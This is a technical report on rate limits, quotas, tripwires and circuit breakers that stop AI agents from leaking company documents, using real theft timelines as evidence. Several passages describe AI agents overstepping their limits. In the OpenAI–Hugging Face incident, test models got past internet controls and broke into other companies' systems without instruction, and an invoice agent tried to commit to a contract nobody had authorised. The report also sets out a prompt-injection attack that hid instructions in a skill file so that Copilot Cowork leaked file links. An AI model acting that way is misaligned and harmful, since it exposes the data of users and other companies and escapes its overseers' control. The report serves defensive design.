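# Rate and volume limits with automatic circuit breakers for AI agents that retrieve company documents

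## What retrieval limits and circuit breakers are for

Retrieval limits cap how fast and how much an AI agent may read from a company's document stores. A circuit breaker backs them up by automatically suspending the agent's access when its reading exceeds set bounds. Agents now read contracts, policies and customer files on behalf of employees, and they read much faster than people can. If a thief gets hold of an agent's credentials, or the agent itself goes wrong, that speed also makes exfiltration faster. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation, and a company cannot recall a copied file the way it can restore a deleted one from a backup. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, makes the same point about agents that only read, whose disclosures can be permanent even if they change nothing in the system.

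### How an agent reaches documents

In this report, an agent is software driven by a language model that chooses and makes its own calls to tools and data sources. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* describes a cycle in which the agent takes in information, reasons about it, acts on the result, and repeats until it reaches its goal or a stopping point. An agent checking a contract might search for the supplier's name, read a few passages, open two files in full, notice a reference to an earlier amendment and search again. Nobody writes that sequence in advance, so the number of documents it will take isn't fixed.

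The agent can get at company documents in several ways. A search finds the files that match a query. Passage retrieval returns extracts of their text, which the agent gives to its language model to use in an answer. Microsoft 365 has separate programming interfaces (APIs) for search and passage retrieval, as Office 365 IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026) explains. A download delivers the whole file. Connectors let the agent reach material held in other companies' products. Many organisations link their agents to all of this through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools.

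Microsoft's Copilot Retrieval API draws on SharePoint (shared document libraries), OneDrive (individual employees' files) and connectors, and returns up to 25 extracts per request in no particular order. Microsoft therefore advises developers not to ask for fewer without a strict reason, and to pass every extract to the model. An agent that follows this advice reads a lot of text it never uses, even in ordinary work, and any limit has to allow for that.

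### Delegated authority and own authority

The agent must present an access token to use any of these routes. The token is a digital pass that the company's identity system issues and the data source checks. Its authority comes from either a user or the agent's own account.

Under delegated authority, the agent acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can reach. In Microsoft's example, an application with the Files.Read.All permission acts for a user called Tom. It can read the files Tom created, the files colleagues shared with him directly or through a group, and the files he can access through an administrative role. If an administrator grants the same permission to the application in its own right, the application can read every file in the organisation. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* calls this "fully unconstrained access" to whatever the permission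 covers, and recommends it only where a job needs it, such as a backup that runs without a user and spans many people's data.

The kind of authority an agent needs depends largely on how it works. Microsoft's *Key concepts* separates assistive agents, which typically work through a chat window for a signed-in person, from autonomous agents, which run in the background under their own non-human identity (an account or credential used by software instead of a person). In Microsoft's scheme, this identity has permissions but no key. A template called a blueprint holds the key and obtains access tokens for every agent identity that administrators create from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that a thief who steals one blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to use all the agents created from it.

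Delegation limits the possible damage, but less than one might hope, because an agent acting for an employee can open the files that employee can. After years of shared folders and group memberships, even an ordinary employee may be able to open a great many files unrelated to the job.

### What permissions leave open

Microsoft names permissions such as Files.Read.All after a resource, an operation and a constraint. This one allows an agent to read all files. Other constraints narrow the set, for instance to items the application owns, and Microsoft bars agent identities from some high-risk permissions altogether. But these constraints don't limit how many of the permitted files an agent reads or how quickly, so an agent with permission to read a million files may read them all in one night.

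The worked examples in this report use an invented company with 6,000 Microsoft 365 licences, 400 agents, and 2 million documents averaging 1 MB each, or about 2 terabytes in all. One of the agents reviews contracts. It reads 150 distinct documents on a normal working day and has never read more than 350 in a day. Suppose an administrator has granted this agent Files.Read.All in its own right, a permission that lets it read every document and doesn't limit how fast it does so. At its normal pace, the agent would need more than 13,000 working days, or over fifty years, to read the whole store. A script using the same credential at ten documents a second would finish in about 56 hours.

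The company could grant narrower permissions, and sometimes it should. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the task at hand. If a task concerns a single supplier's folder, a permission limited to that folder protects more than any quota, because a thief who steals it cannot read any file outside the folder. The contract-review agent is harder to confine because it follows references from one agreement to the next, so no administrator can list its 150 documents in advance. Its permission has to cover everything it might need, which is always far more than it will read.

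Many companies also don't follow the advice. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the vendor Cequence Security. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege the work required.

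Data sources impose some limits of their own. The Retrieval API accepts 200 requests per user per hour, which can return up to 5,000 extracts. If each extract came from a different document, a caller could retrieve 33 times as many documents in an hour as the contract-review agent normally does in a day. The cap is the same whatever the user's job, so a company that wants a limit suited to one agent's work has to set its own.

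### Theft, deception and malfunction

Three kinds of failure can turn permitted reading into a leak. One is credential theft, which may not involve the agent. The thief uses the stolen credential to call the data source directly from another machine, with whatever access the credential grants. Several large thefts in recent years happened this way. The data source can check that a credential is genuine, but that isn't evidence that its holder is doing the assigned job. OpenAI bases much of its guidance on this distinction.

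Prompt injection misdirects an agent without stealing its credential. An attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model treats them as part of its own instructions. A supplier could hide a line in a draft contract telling the agent to collect every document about competing bids and quote from them in its reply. The agent would then retrieve those documents using its own valid access. OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the next risks are the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

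An agent can also malfunction or overreach without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The agent is technically able to take each step, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. OWASP (2025) includes "rogue agents" among its risks for agent software and cites an incident at Replit, a coding platform. More ordinary errors can do as much harm to documents. A developer can use a filter to restrict a Retrieval API query to one folder, but if the filter contains a syntax error, the query still succeeds without the restriction. An agent built to search one client's folder would then search everything its identity can access in that data source.

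In the Cequence survey, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act outside their intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Cequence sells security products, and "out of scope" covers any action, so the 65% figure does not measure how often agents read too much. The survey's figures on response times are more useful. Only 32.2% of enterprises could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent reading ten documents a second would read 144,000 in four hours. Containment time, from the first illegitimate read until access stops, therefore matters as much as detection.

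These failures need different fixes, such as better key storage for stolen keys and more resistant models for prompt injection, and neither fix helps with the other problem. But at the data source, a bulk leak looks much the same whatever its cause, because it consists of too many valid requests. A limit on reading can therefore take effect before anyone knows what went wrong. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, argues in OWASP's announcement (2026) that systems should be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what it can access.

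### Limits, thresholds and tripwires

A rate limit caps how fast an identity may read, measured, for example, in documents per minute. A volume limit, or quota, caps how much it may read over a period, such as 
the number of distinct documents per day. Both are fixed numbers, and the simplest response to an excess request is to reject it.

An anomaly threshold is based on the agent's own history. The company records the agent's normal reading as a baseline and chooses how far new activity can depart from it before triggering an alert or a cut-off. A tripwire is a single event that triggers a response regardless of volume, such as opening a decoy document that no legitimate task requires. Any of these can set off the circuit breaker, which does more than reject a request and suspends the agent's access until set conditions are met.

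Suppose the company allows the contract-review agent 20 documents a minute and 500 distinct documents a day, with an alert at 400. A thief steals the agent's credential and starts requesting 600 documents a minute at two in the morning.

The rate limit takes effect at once, so each minute the data source returns 20 documents and rejects the other 580 requests. By 2:20 the thief has 400 documents, more than the agent has ever read in a day, and the anomaly threshold triggers an alert to the security team. At 2:25 the count reaches the quota of 500 and the circuit breaker suspends access. If one of the first 60 documents had been a decoy, the tripwire would have ended the theft within three minutes. With no controls, the thief would have had 15,000 documents by 2:25 and could have continued for the rest of the night.

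The settings are round numbers for illustration. Losing 500 documents still matters, and the controls have achieved little if the ten most important contracts are among them. A thief who took 100 documents a day would stay under every limit in the example and could be detected only through the decoys.

### From house wiring to company data

The circuit breaker comes from electrical engineering. In the late 1800s companies began to supply electricity to streetcars, factories and homes, and excess current could damage the lines. The Henry Ford's museum note *Circuit Breaker* explains that breakers protected circuits by automatically interrupting the flow during an overload. The heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, and people who plugged in too many appliances sometimes burned their houses down. The software engineer Michael Nygard begins with those fires in a passage from his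 book *Release It!*, which O'Reilly reproduces as *Pattern5.2 Circuit Breaker*.

Toolshed Technologies (2007) published an excerpt from the 2007 book that describes the problem Nygard wanted to solve. A small fault occurs, error recovery makes it worse, and the failure spreads until the whole system is down. It often spreads when one program calls another that has stopped responding, and each unanswered call ties up resources until the caller runs out and fails too.

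Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Nygard with popularising the circuit breaker and shows how it works in a few lines of code. The programmer wraps the risky call in a breaker that counts failures. In Fowler's example, a call fails if it takes longer than 0.01 seconds, a successful call resets the count to zero, and five failures trip the breaker. Further calls then return an error immediately without reaching the failing service. After 0.1 seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through, and normal traffic resumes if that call succeeds.

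Very little of this logic carries over unchanged to protecting data, because exfiltration consists of successful calls. A breaker that counted failures would not trip while a thief copied the entire document store, and every stolen file would reset its count to zero. A data breaker has to count what the source delivers. It must also treat recovery differently, because a successful trial call is good evidence that a broken service has recovered but no evidence that a thief has gone. Fowler notes that a simple breaker needs outside intervention to reset it, and considers that reasonable for electrical breakers in buildings. A breaker for documents is closer to the electrical kind, because someone should find out what tripped it before resetting it.

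Cutting the agent off is also more complicated than refusing a function call. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because an access token already issued to another service may keep working after the task ends, and work already under way may continue after someone revokes the credential.

A false trip, or cut-off triggered by legitimate activity, also does more harm with a data breaker than with a software breaker, which blocks calls that would probably have failed anyway. The calls a data breaker blocks would have succeeded. If the company buys a competitor and the contract-review agent has 900 agreements to read by Friday, a quota of 500 a day causes a false trip and delays the lawyers. During a security incident, a false trip could stop the people and agents tracing the theft, so such a design also needs emergency access, meaning a prearranged,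 time-limited and logged way to exceed the normal limits.

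## How thefts through machine credentials have unfolded

A company has to decide which thefts its limits must stop before it sets them. In 2025 and 2026, victims and investigators published detailed accounts of several thefts, some with timings to the second. Judgements about which control could have acted, and how much it would have saved, are inferences from those accounts. Most of these judgements assume the contract-review agent's limits of 20 documents a minute and 500 a day.

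### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by the software company Salesloft, that talks to visitors on a business's website. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of clients, sales and support requests, and Drift held an access token for each connection. In August 2025, a thief who had broken into Salesloft's systems used those tokens to query the customers' Salesforce records directly, without going through the chat agent.

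*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. Cloudflare (2025), a network services company and one of the victims, put the number of affected organisations in the hundreds, and press reports put it at more than 700.

Four of the thief's queries that Google published only counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. In another, the thief requested the names, job titles and contact details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently. A further query was for up to 10,000 support cases at once. The thief later searched the stolen text for passwords and keys to cloud services, and Larsen and colleagues conclude that collecting such credentials was the main aim. The thief also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

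On 9 August the thief also used Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google eventually advised Drift's customers to treat every authentication token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access tokens and the refresh tokens that can obtain new ones, which contained the campaign after 12 days.

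A limit on requests would have counted the 10,000-row query as one request. A limit of 500 records a day could have blocked the query or stopped delivery after 500 rows. The queries that only counted records would have passed any volume limit, since each returned one number. But a website chat agent has little reason to ask how many support cases a company holds, so an automatic rule against such queries could have suspended the connection before the large export.

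### Cloudflare's timeline

Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it and Salesforce to manage customer support. Its investigators reconstructed the theft from residual logs. The earliest sign they found was from 9 August, when the thief tried a Cloudflare API token of unclear origin that proved invalid. The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system three days later. In the table, the first two columns follow Cloudflare's account and the last two are inference.

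| Time (UTC), August 2025 | What the thief did | Control that could have acted | Already lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record in the system | Tripwire on an unfamiliar network address | No customer records |
| 13th, 19:33 | Ran a broad query on support cases | Quota on records returned | Part of that query's results, up to the quota |
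| 14th, 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users | Tripwire on counting queries | Results of the query on the 13th |
| 14th, 04:34 | Asked for up to 5,000 rows on which staff had handled cases | Quota on records returned | The same, plus rows up to the quota |
| 14th, 11:09 | Looked up the usage limits of Salesforce's programming interface | Tripwire on that lookup | Results of the earlier queries |
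| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | Tripwire on counting queries | Results of the earlier queries |
| 17th, 11:11:56 | Started a bulk export of the support cases | Size check before delivery | Results of the earlier queries |
| 17th, 11:15:18 | Finished the export | None | The text of the support cases, without attachments |

The thief was in the system for more than four and a half days before the export, and inactive for about two of them. The export ran on a Sunday, took three minutes and 22 seconds, and came from a network address the thief hadn't used at Cloudflare before. Even if an alert had gone out the moment it began, the person on call would have had only that long to read the alert, understand it and revoke the credential. If the data left at a steady pace, an automatic cut-off after one minute would have stopped about 70% of it from leaving. A size check before the job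 started could have prevented the export altogether. Salesforce could count the cases on request, and the thief had requested a count one second before starting the job.

Cloudflare believes the thief learned from the lookup on 14 August which limits to respect to avoid detection. Those limits were still loose enough to let the thief copy the support cases in one job. A company's own quota would have to be much tighter, and no one should be able to look it up with an agent's credential.

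Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export and three days after Salesloft revoked the connections. Its staff then searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, though Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. The company replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity involving them.

A quota only partly protects secrets like these. Suppose the 104 API tokens had been in 104 different support cases out of 100,000. A thief limited to 500 cases chosen at random would have had about a 40% chance of getting at least one token, and would have done far better with the same 500 if able to search for the word "token" first.

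Microsoft describes similar thefts in November 2025, through applications published by Gainsight, and in June 2026, through Klue, a market intelligence platform. In both, thieves used trusted connections to explore, query and copy customers' Salesforce records. Microsoft found that the activity often looked the same as legitimate use and set off none of the usual sign-in alarms. It has since added alerts for when a connected application starts working from a new network address or reading new types of record. Such alerts might have caught Cloudflare's thief on the first evening, if Drift normally connected from a stable set of addresses and something acted on the alert.

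### Copying from SharePoint and OneDrive

The Drift theft exposed customer records. Two other groups targeted the kind of document stores that company agents search. Both began by deceiving employees, so the first credentials they stole belonged to people, but scripts did much of the copying. A thief who took over an agent with delegated authority could have copied the same files.

One of the groups, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-2949, persuaded employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, to approve prompts that let it reset their passwords. It first looked for documents about remote access to the company's network. Then it began copying files in bulk, once downloading thousands from OneDrive in a single action. It repeated the theft from every account it had taken, probably because each person could open different folders.

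A quota of 500 documents a day would have cut each of those downloads short, but each additional account would have given the group another 500. After its first success, the group took over three more accounts, enough for 2,000 documents a day in total. If all 400 agents at the invented company had the contract-review agent's quota, a thief who controlled them all could take 200,000 documents a day, a tenth of the store, without any agent exceeding its limit. A thief with the credentials of a shared blueprint might have that control. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total its agents can read.

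Storm-2949 then moved into the victim's systems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It changed the access settings of a key vault, a store for passwords and cryptographic keys, and opened dozens of secrets within four minutes. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the victim's main production application, which the group had repeatedly failed to enter. The contract-review agent's rate limit would have allowed 80 reads in four minutes, so it might not have slowed the group. A tripwire on changes to the vault's access settings could have acted before the group opened the first secret.

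Ordinary permissions stopped the group twice, first when it tried to add its own credential to an application's identity and later when it tried to read the vault through a virtual machine's identity. In both cases, the identities lacked the necessary rights.

The other group called itself BlackFile, and Google tracks it as UNC6671. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK. Callers posing as IT support directed employees to a fake sign-in page, captured their passwords and security codes in real time, and registered their own device on the account. In several cases the group searched the company's files for "confidential" and "SSN" (social security number). It then copied files by script, taking more than a million from one victim.

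If the stolen account had been under the contract-review agent's limits, the breaker would have tripped after 25 minutes and 500 files, or 0.05% of the total, assuming it counted the right events. BlackFile often fetched files in a way that Microsoft 365 recorded as "FileAccessed" instead of "FileDownloaded". In February 2026 a victim's log recorded the copying of an old agreement from a legal archive as a download, but in March another log recorded the copying of a production report as access. A breaker that counted only downloads would have missed every file recorded as accessed.

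The searches came before much of the copying, so a circuit breaker triggered by them could have prevented the copying that followed. The choice of trigger words would matter, though. Nearly every contract contains the word "confidential", and a contract-review agent may have good reason to search for it. It has much less reason to search for social security numbers.

BlackFile usually opened negotiations by demanding millions of dollars and often lowered the demand to low six figures once a victim engaged. It announced in May 2026 that it was shutting down "under this name". SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* reports that the group has since operated as Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon. Microsoft (2026) has tracked a set of intrusions since May in which an unusual sign-in led to heavy use of Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft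 365, and to downloads from SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft considers the sequence consistent with automated collection.

### Attackers who use agents

By the autumn of 2026, some attackers were using AI agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes how they used ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents on offensive security work. The attackers used it to search GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the secrets that applications use to prove their identity. Their agents then used the compromised applications to carry out various actions inside the affected organisations.

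Two weeks earlier, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) had described how a group it calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up a supply chain attack involving ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service providers. The attack let the group abuse application credentials across Microsoft 365 environments.

These cases are closer than the telephone frauds to the danger for company agents, because an application's secret is a machine credential and some applications have their own permissions. A limit of 500 documents a day would cap the first day's loss at 500 documents for each compromised application, even if an agent did the copying.

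Defenders might have less time before the export in future, however. The thief who stole from Cloudflare took days to learn how the support system worked. An agent could plausibly do the same in minutes, and at many companies at once. A security team that relies on the next morning's log review to spot reconnaissance would then be too late, so tripwires for this stage would have to suspend access automatically.

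### Leaks without a stolen credential

Documents can also leak without anyone stealing the agent's credentials. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrates a prompt injection attack on Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works across a user's email, messages and files with that user's permissions. PromptArmor hid five lines of instructions in an 81-line skill file, a file that tells the agent how to do a particular kind of task. In the demonstration, a user uploads the file and asks for a recap of the week's work. The agent obtains download links for the user's recent files and hides them in a Teams message to the user. When the user opens the message, the links go to the attacker, who can download the files without signing in.

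According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts a message. PromptArmor found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also succeeded with Claude Opus 4.7, then among the strongest models. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents, so the attack leaked more files than it did with the automatic model setting.

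No sensible volume limit would have stopped this. If the week's work came to 30 files, the agent would have used 6% of a 500-document quota, all on files that the user was allowed to open and had asked it to review. A tripwire on download links could have acted at the first link, since a written recap doesn't need any. It would also have had to cancel that link, because the attacker could otherwise download the file later without the agent.

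PromptArmor mainly advises cutting back excessive permissions. Administrators can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, but people can then open the files only in a browser, not in applications such as Word.

An agent can do harm without an attacker, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, learned in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an autonomous agent system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials over a weekend. At the time, the company did not know who was responsible.

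The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their test tasks, although no human had told them to. Most already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

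*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 recorded actions over about four and a half days, and dates the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the cut-off to 13 July. That averages fewer than three actions a minute, although there may have been much faster bursts. A limit of 20 actions a minute could have missed most of the activity. A tripwire that acted when anyone used the credentials of Hugging Face's data-processing servers for another purpose might have worked better. It could have acted on 11 or 12 July, after the agents had extracted the first credentials but before they had spread through several internal clusters.

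A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An automatic suspension in response to the alert would have come two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

It is less certain that a circuit breaker would have kept the agents stopped. In early July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access by another route. The responders had not yet understood that the agents were sharing their discoveries with one another. A circuit breaker would have had the same problem if someone had reset it without finding out what tripped it.

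### What the design has to meet

Thieves often look around before they copy data, and the best time to stop them is before the copying starts. But listing record types or counting support cases moves almost no data, so it won't trigger a volume limit. To catch them at this stage, the company has to watch for kinds of requests that an agent's job doesn't call for, and for credentials used from unfamiliar places.

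People are too slow to stop an export once it has started. Even among the enterprises in the Cequence survey that could contain an agent automatically within minutes, some would have been too late to stop an export that lasted 202 seconds. The cut-off has to happen without waiting for approval, and a very large request needs a check before the data source delivers the first record.

The data sources generally accepted the credentials because they were valid. Limits therefore have to apply to every identity, however strongly it has authenticated, and a further cap has to apply across identities so that a thief who controls several cannot combine their quotas.

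Small thefts are the hardest to stop with these limits. The contract-review agent needs 150 documents on a normal day, so its quota cannot be low enough to prevent the theft of a few dozen passwords or one week's confidential files. The company has to keep such material out of the agent's reach where it can and put tripwires around the rest.

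## Choosing whom to count, what to count and where

To enforce a quota of 500 documents a day, a company has to decide whose reading counts towards it, what counts as reading a document, and which system keeps the count. A poor choice can let a thief take several times the quota, or cut off agents doing legitimate work.

### Credentials, task runs and people

Every request carries a credential, so it is easiest to count by credential. That works if each agent has one credential that it doesn't share. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a hurried team breaks this condition by connecting a new procurement agent through an existing service account with broad permissions.

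Suppose ten agents at the invented company share one service account, and each reads as much as the contract-review agent. Together they read 1,500 documents on a normal day, so a quota of 500 would cut off all ten during the morning. If administrators raise the quota to 5,000, a thief with the credential can take 3,500 documents on top of the agents' normal reading before the breaker stops all ten agents, and the log would show only the account.

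A limit on each credential also gives an agent three quotas if it uses separate credentials for SharePoint, the email archive and the contract database. Replacing a key can temporarily double an allowance if the old and new keys both work during the changeover. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for gateways between agents and company applications, recommends this overlap.

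OpenPort requires a rate limit on each combination of credential and network address, and its reference version allows 240 requests a minute. Each combination is counted separately, so a thief using one stolen key from ten addresses could make 2,400 requests a minute. At one document per request, the thief could copy the invented company's whole store in about 14 hours. Operators can close this gap by restricting each key to approved addresses. OpenPort also recommends, but doesn't require, separate quotas for each application, workspace, tool and type of request. An application's quota covers all its keys, so it matters more against document theft than the required limit does.

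Cloudflare's Agent Access Model ties credentials to the task run instead. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* calls all the work in one run a "task execution graph". When the run starts, a broker issues a credential that names the agent, the task and the person or system the agent acts for. The credential expires no later than the task and works only with a second key, so a thief can't use a stolen credential alone. The software around the model holds that key and never gives it to the model. Each log record includes the run, the kind of task, the person or system that started it, the operation, the resource and the outcome, as well as the amount of data returned if the source reports it.

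With such records, a company can count the documents read in each run as well as by each agent. If the contract-review agent normally does five runs a day of about 30 documents each, a limit of 100 per run would stop a hijacked run well before the agent reached its quota of 500. But the count restarts with each new run. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a database gateway that gives each approved task its own budget, and notes that two approved tasks on the same data double the amount that can get out. A company that limits each run therefore also needs to limit the agent's total across runs.

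The person served matters too, especially where agents have delegated authority. A lawyer with six agents, each with a daily quota of 500 documents, could have them read 3,000 documents in a day, and so could a thief who took over the lawyer's account. Counting reads per person would cover all six agents, but it works less well for an agent that serves a whole team. Silverlock describes an agent that acts for both Alice and Bob, although only Alice may see revenue data, and calls access control for such agents an open problem. Counting is difficult for the same reason. If the agent stores an answer prepared for Alice and reuses it for Bob, Bob receives the information without a new read.

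### Sub-agents

A run may split its work among sub-agents. If the gateway treated each one as a new run, a run with a limit of 100 documents could start ten sub-agents and read 1,000 more through them.

One solution is for sub-agents to share their parent's budget. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) do this in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* by attaching the budget to the whole chain of credentials that descends from the owner. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring the work of agents, instead gives each sub-agent its own allowance and subtracts it from the parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a sub-agent minus 50 would have raised the parent's allowance by 50. The developers fixed this in the next version.

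Splitting a run's document budget among sub-agents can leave part of it unused. If four sub-agents get 25 documents each, one that needs 30 has to stop even if the others have read only five each. A shared pool avoids that, but one runaway sub-agent can use it all up. Both designs cap the run at 100 documents, so they limit theft equally well, and the pool is usually more practical.

### Nested counters

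Since a limit at any single level leaves a gap, a careful design counts every read against limits at several levels and allows it only if it would exceed none of them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, counts calls and bytes this way, against the acting process and every process above it. The table shows one read by a sub-agent of the contract-review agent, with invented limits.

| Counter | Limit | Before the read | After the read |
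|---|---|---|---|
| This task run, with its sub-agents | 100 per run | 62 | 63 |
| Contract-review agent | 500 a day | 214 | 215 |
| Lawyer served, across all agents | 800 a day | 390 | 391 |
| Legal department's agents | 2,000 a day | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| All 400 agents | 80,000 a day | 41,300 | 41,301 |

This read goes through, but the next new document will be blocked because the legal department's agents have reached their limit of 2,000. With the counter for all agents, a thief who had every agent's credentials could take at most 80,000 documents a day, compared with 200,000 under the agents' own quotas alone.

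Counts of distinct documents can't be summed from one level to the next. If two runs of an agent open the same framework agreement, each run's count rises by one, but the agent's count rises by only one in total. The system therefore has to keep a list of document identifiers at every level.

Simultaneous requests can also get past a counter. Suppose the agent has read 495 documents, and ten sub-agents each ask for five more at the same moment. If the gateway checks all ten requests before it records any of them, they all pass and the total reaches 545. *Agent libOS* can reserve the largest amount a request might use before sending it, and correct the figure afterwards. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum. Wu's gateway holds results back until it has updated the count.

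With a shared counter, one hijacked agent could use up the legal department's 2,000-document budget and stop everyone else's work. Parkinson and colleagues warn that budgets in general allow this kind of attack. A low limit on each run makes it harder, because the hijacked run would stop at 100 documents.

SharePoint Online, Microsoft's cloud version of SharePoint, has nested limits on each application within a customer's organisation, on all the applications acting for one user, and on the organisation as a whole. Some customers got round the application limit by registering the same backup software several times. Veeam's *Impact of Multiple Backup Applications on Performance* acknowledges that the company, which makes backup software, used to recommend this. Microsoft's rules forbid separate registrations for applications that do essentially the same work. According to Veeam's *Support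 Statement — Microsoft 365 Changes to Throttling Enforcement* (2026), Microsoft announced that it would enforce the rule from 1 March 2026 by throttling similar applications together. Customers who keep data in several regions still get separate limits and separate usage counts in each.

Microsoft's rule is meant to keep the service fast, but it also makes sense for security. A company should apply one shared quota to all credentials that serve the same job, so that a developer who registers the contract-review agent three times still gets only one quota. To do this, the company needs an inventory that links each credential to an agent, and a very low default limit for any credential missing from the inventory.

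### Requests, documents and bytes

Suppose the contract-review agent sends one query for passages about termination fees. It gets back 25 extracts of about 2,000 characters each, from 18 documents, two of them confidential. The table compares this query with downloading one large scanned drawing and with exporting 10,000 ordinary documents in bulk. In the last row, a confidential document counts as ten ordinary ones.

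| Measure | Passage query | Scanned drawing | Bulk export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual file downloads | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extracts | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct documents | 18 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Data | 50 KB | 40 MB | 10 GB |
| Weighted documents | 36 | 1 | 10,000 |

A limit on requests counts the drawing, the query and the export equally. A limit on bytes counts the drawing 800 times as heavily as the query, although the query exposed text from 18 documents. A limit on file downloads doesn't count the query or the export at all.

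Counting requests is a poor way to measure retrieval whenever the caller can choose how much each one returns. In *memorywire* (2026), a format for the memories that agents store, one recall request returns five entries by default and up to 1,000 if the caller asks for them. SharePoint instead limits applications by "resource units", which reflect how complex a request is. Microsoft counts a query for the changes since the last scan as only one unit to encourage efficient scanning, although the answer can cover many items. A thief surveying the store would also use only one unit for each such query.

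Wu tested the alternative of counting distinct items. A scripted agent sent 100 queries, many of them repetitive, to a small database. Wu limited rows, queries or distinct facts to 70% of the script's total and ran the script in three different orders. Under the row and query limits, the agent still retrieved all 18 of the facts behind the answers in every order, presumably because so many queries were repetitive. The limit on distinct facts stopped it at 12.

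To achieve that accuracy, the gateway has to work out which facts each answer depends on, and new queries took about 22 to 144 times as long as they would have without the gateway. Documents are much easier to count, because each already has an identifier and the counter only has to check whether that identifier is on the day's list. Distinct documents should therefore be the main measure, with a byte limit as a backup for unusually large files.

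### Extracts, summaries and exports

The company still has to decide how to count a partial read. If each extract counts as a whole document, ten searches like the one in the table could use up 180 of the agent's 500 documents, much of it on text the agent never needed. If extracts don't count at all, a thief can copy documents one passage at a time without reaching the limit.

*PlanTwin* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which an outside AI model could learn too much about a private object through repeated questions. Its system tracks how much it has disclosed about each object and blocks any answer that would push the total past a threshold. A document counter could similarly add a document to its total once the extracts pass, say, a tenth of the text, with a separate limit on the number of extracts. Ordinary search results should count towards the extract limit too, since a title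 and a two-line snippet can reveal a planned redundancy without anyone opening the file.

The counter should count what an agent reads, however little it writes. If an agent reads 60 contracts and writes a one-page summary, a counter that measures only output will record one page. Wu makes the same point about databases, where a one-row total may draw on millions of rows, and sets a separate budget for the facts behind an answer.

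A bulk export may leave only one record. Microsoft's eDiscovery tools, which lawyers use to collect documents for a case, log a single event when someone submits an export. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* explains that the event for exporting a set of documents under review lists their identifiers, so a counter could count each one. The event for exporting straight from a search gives the search's name and query instead. A counter would have to repeat the search to count the exported documents, and the export might be over by then. Agents that need such exports should have to pass a size check first.

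### Sensitivity weights

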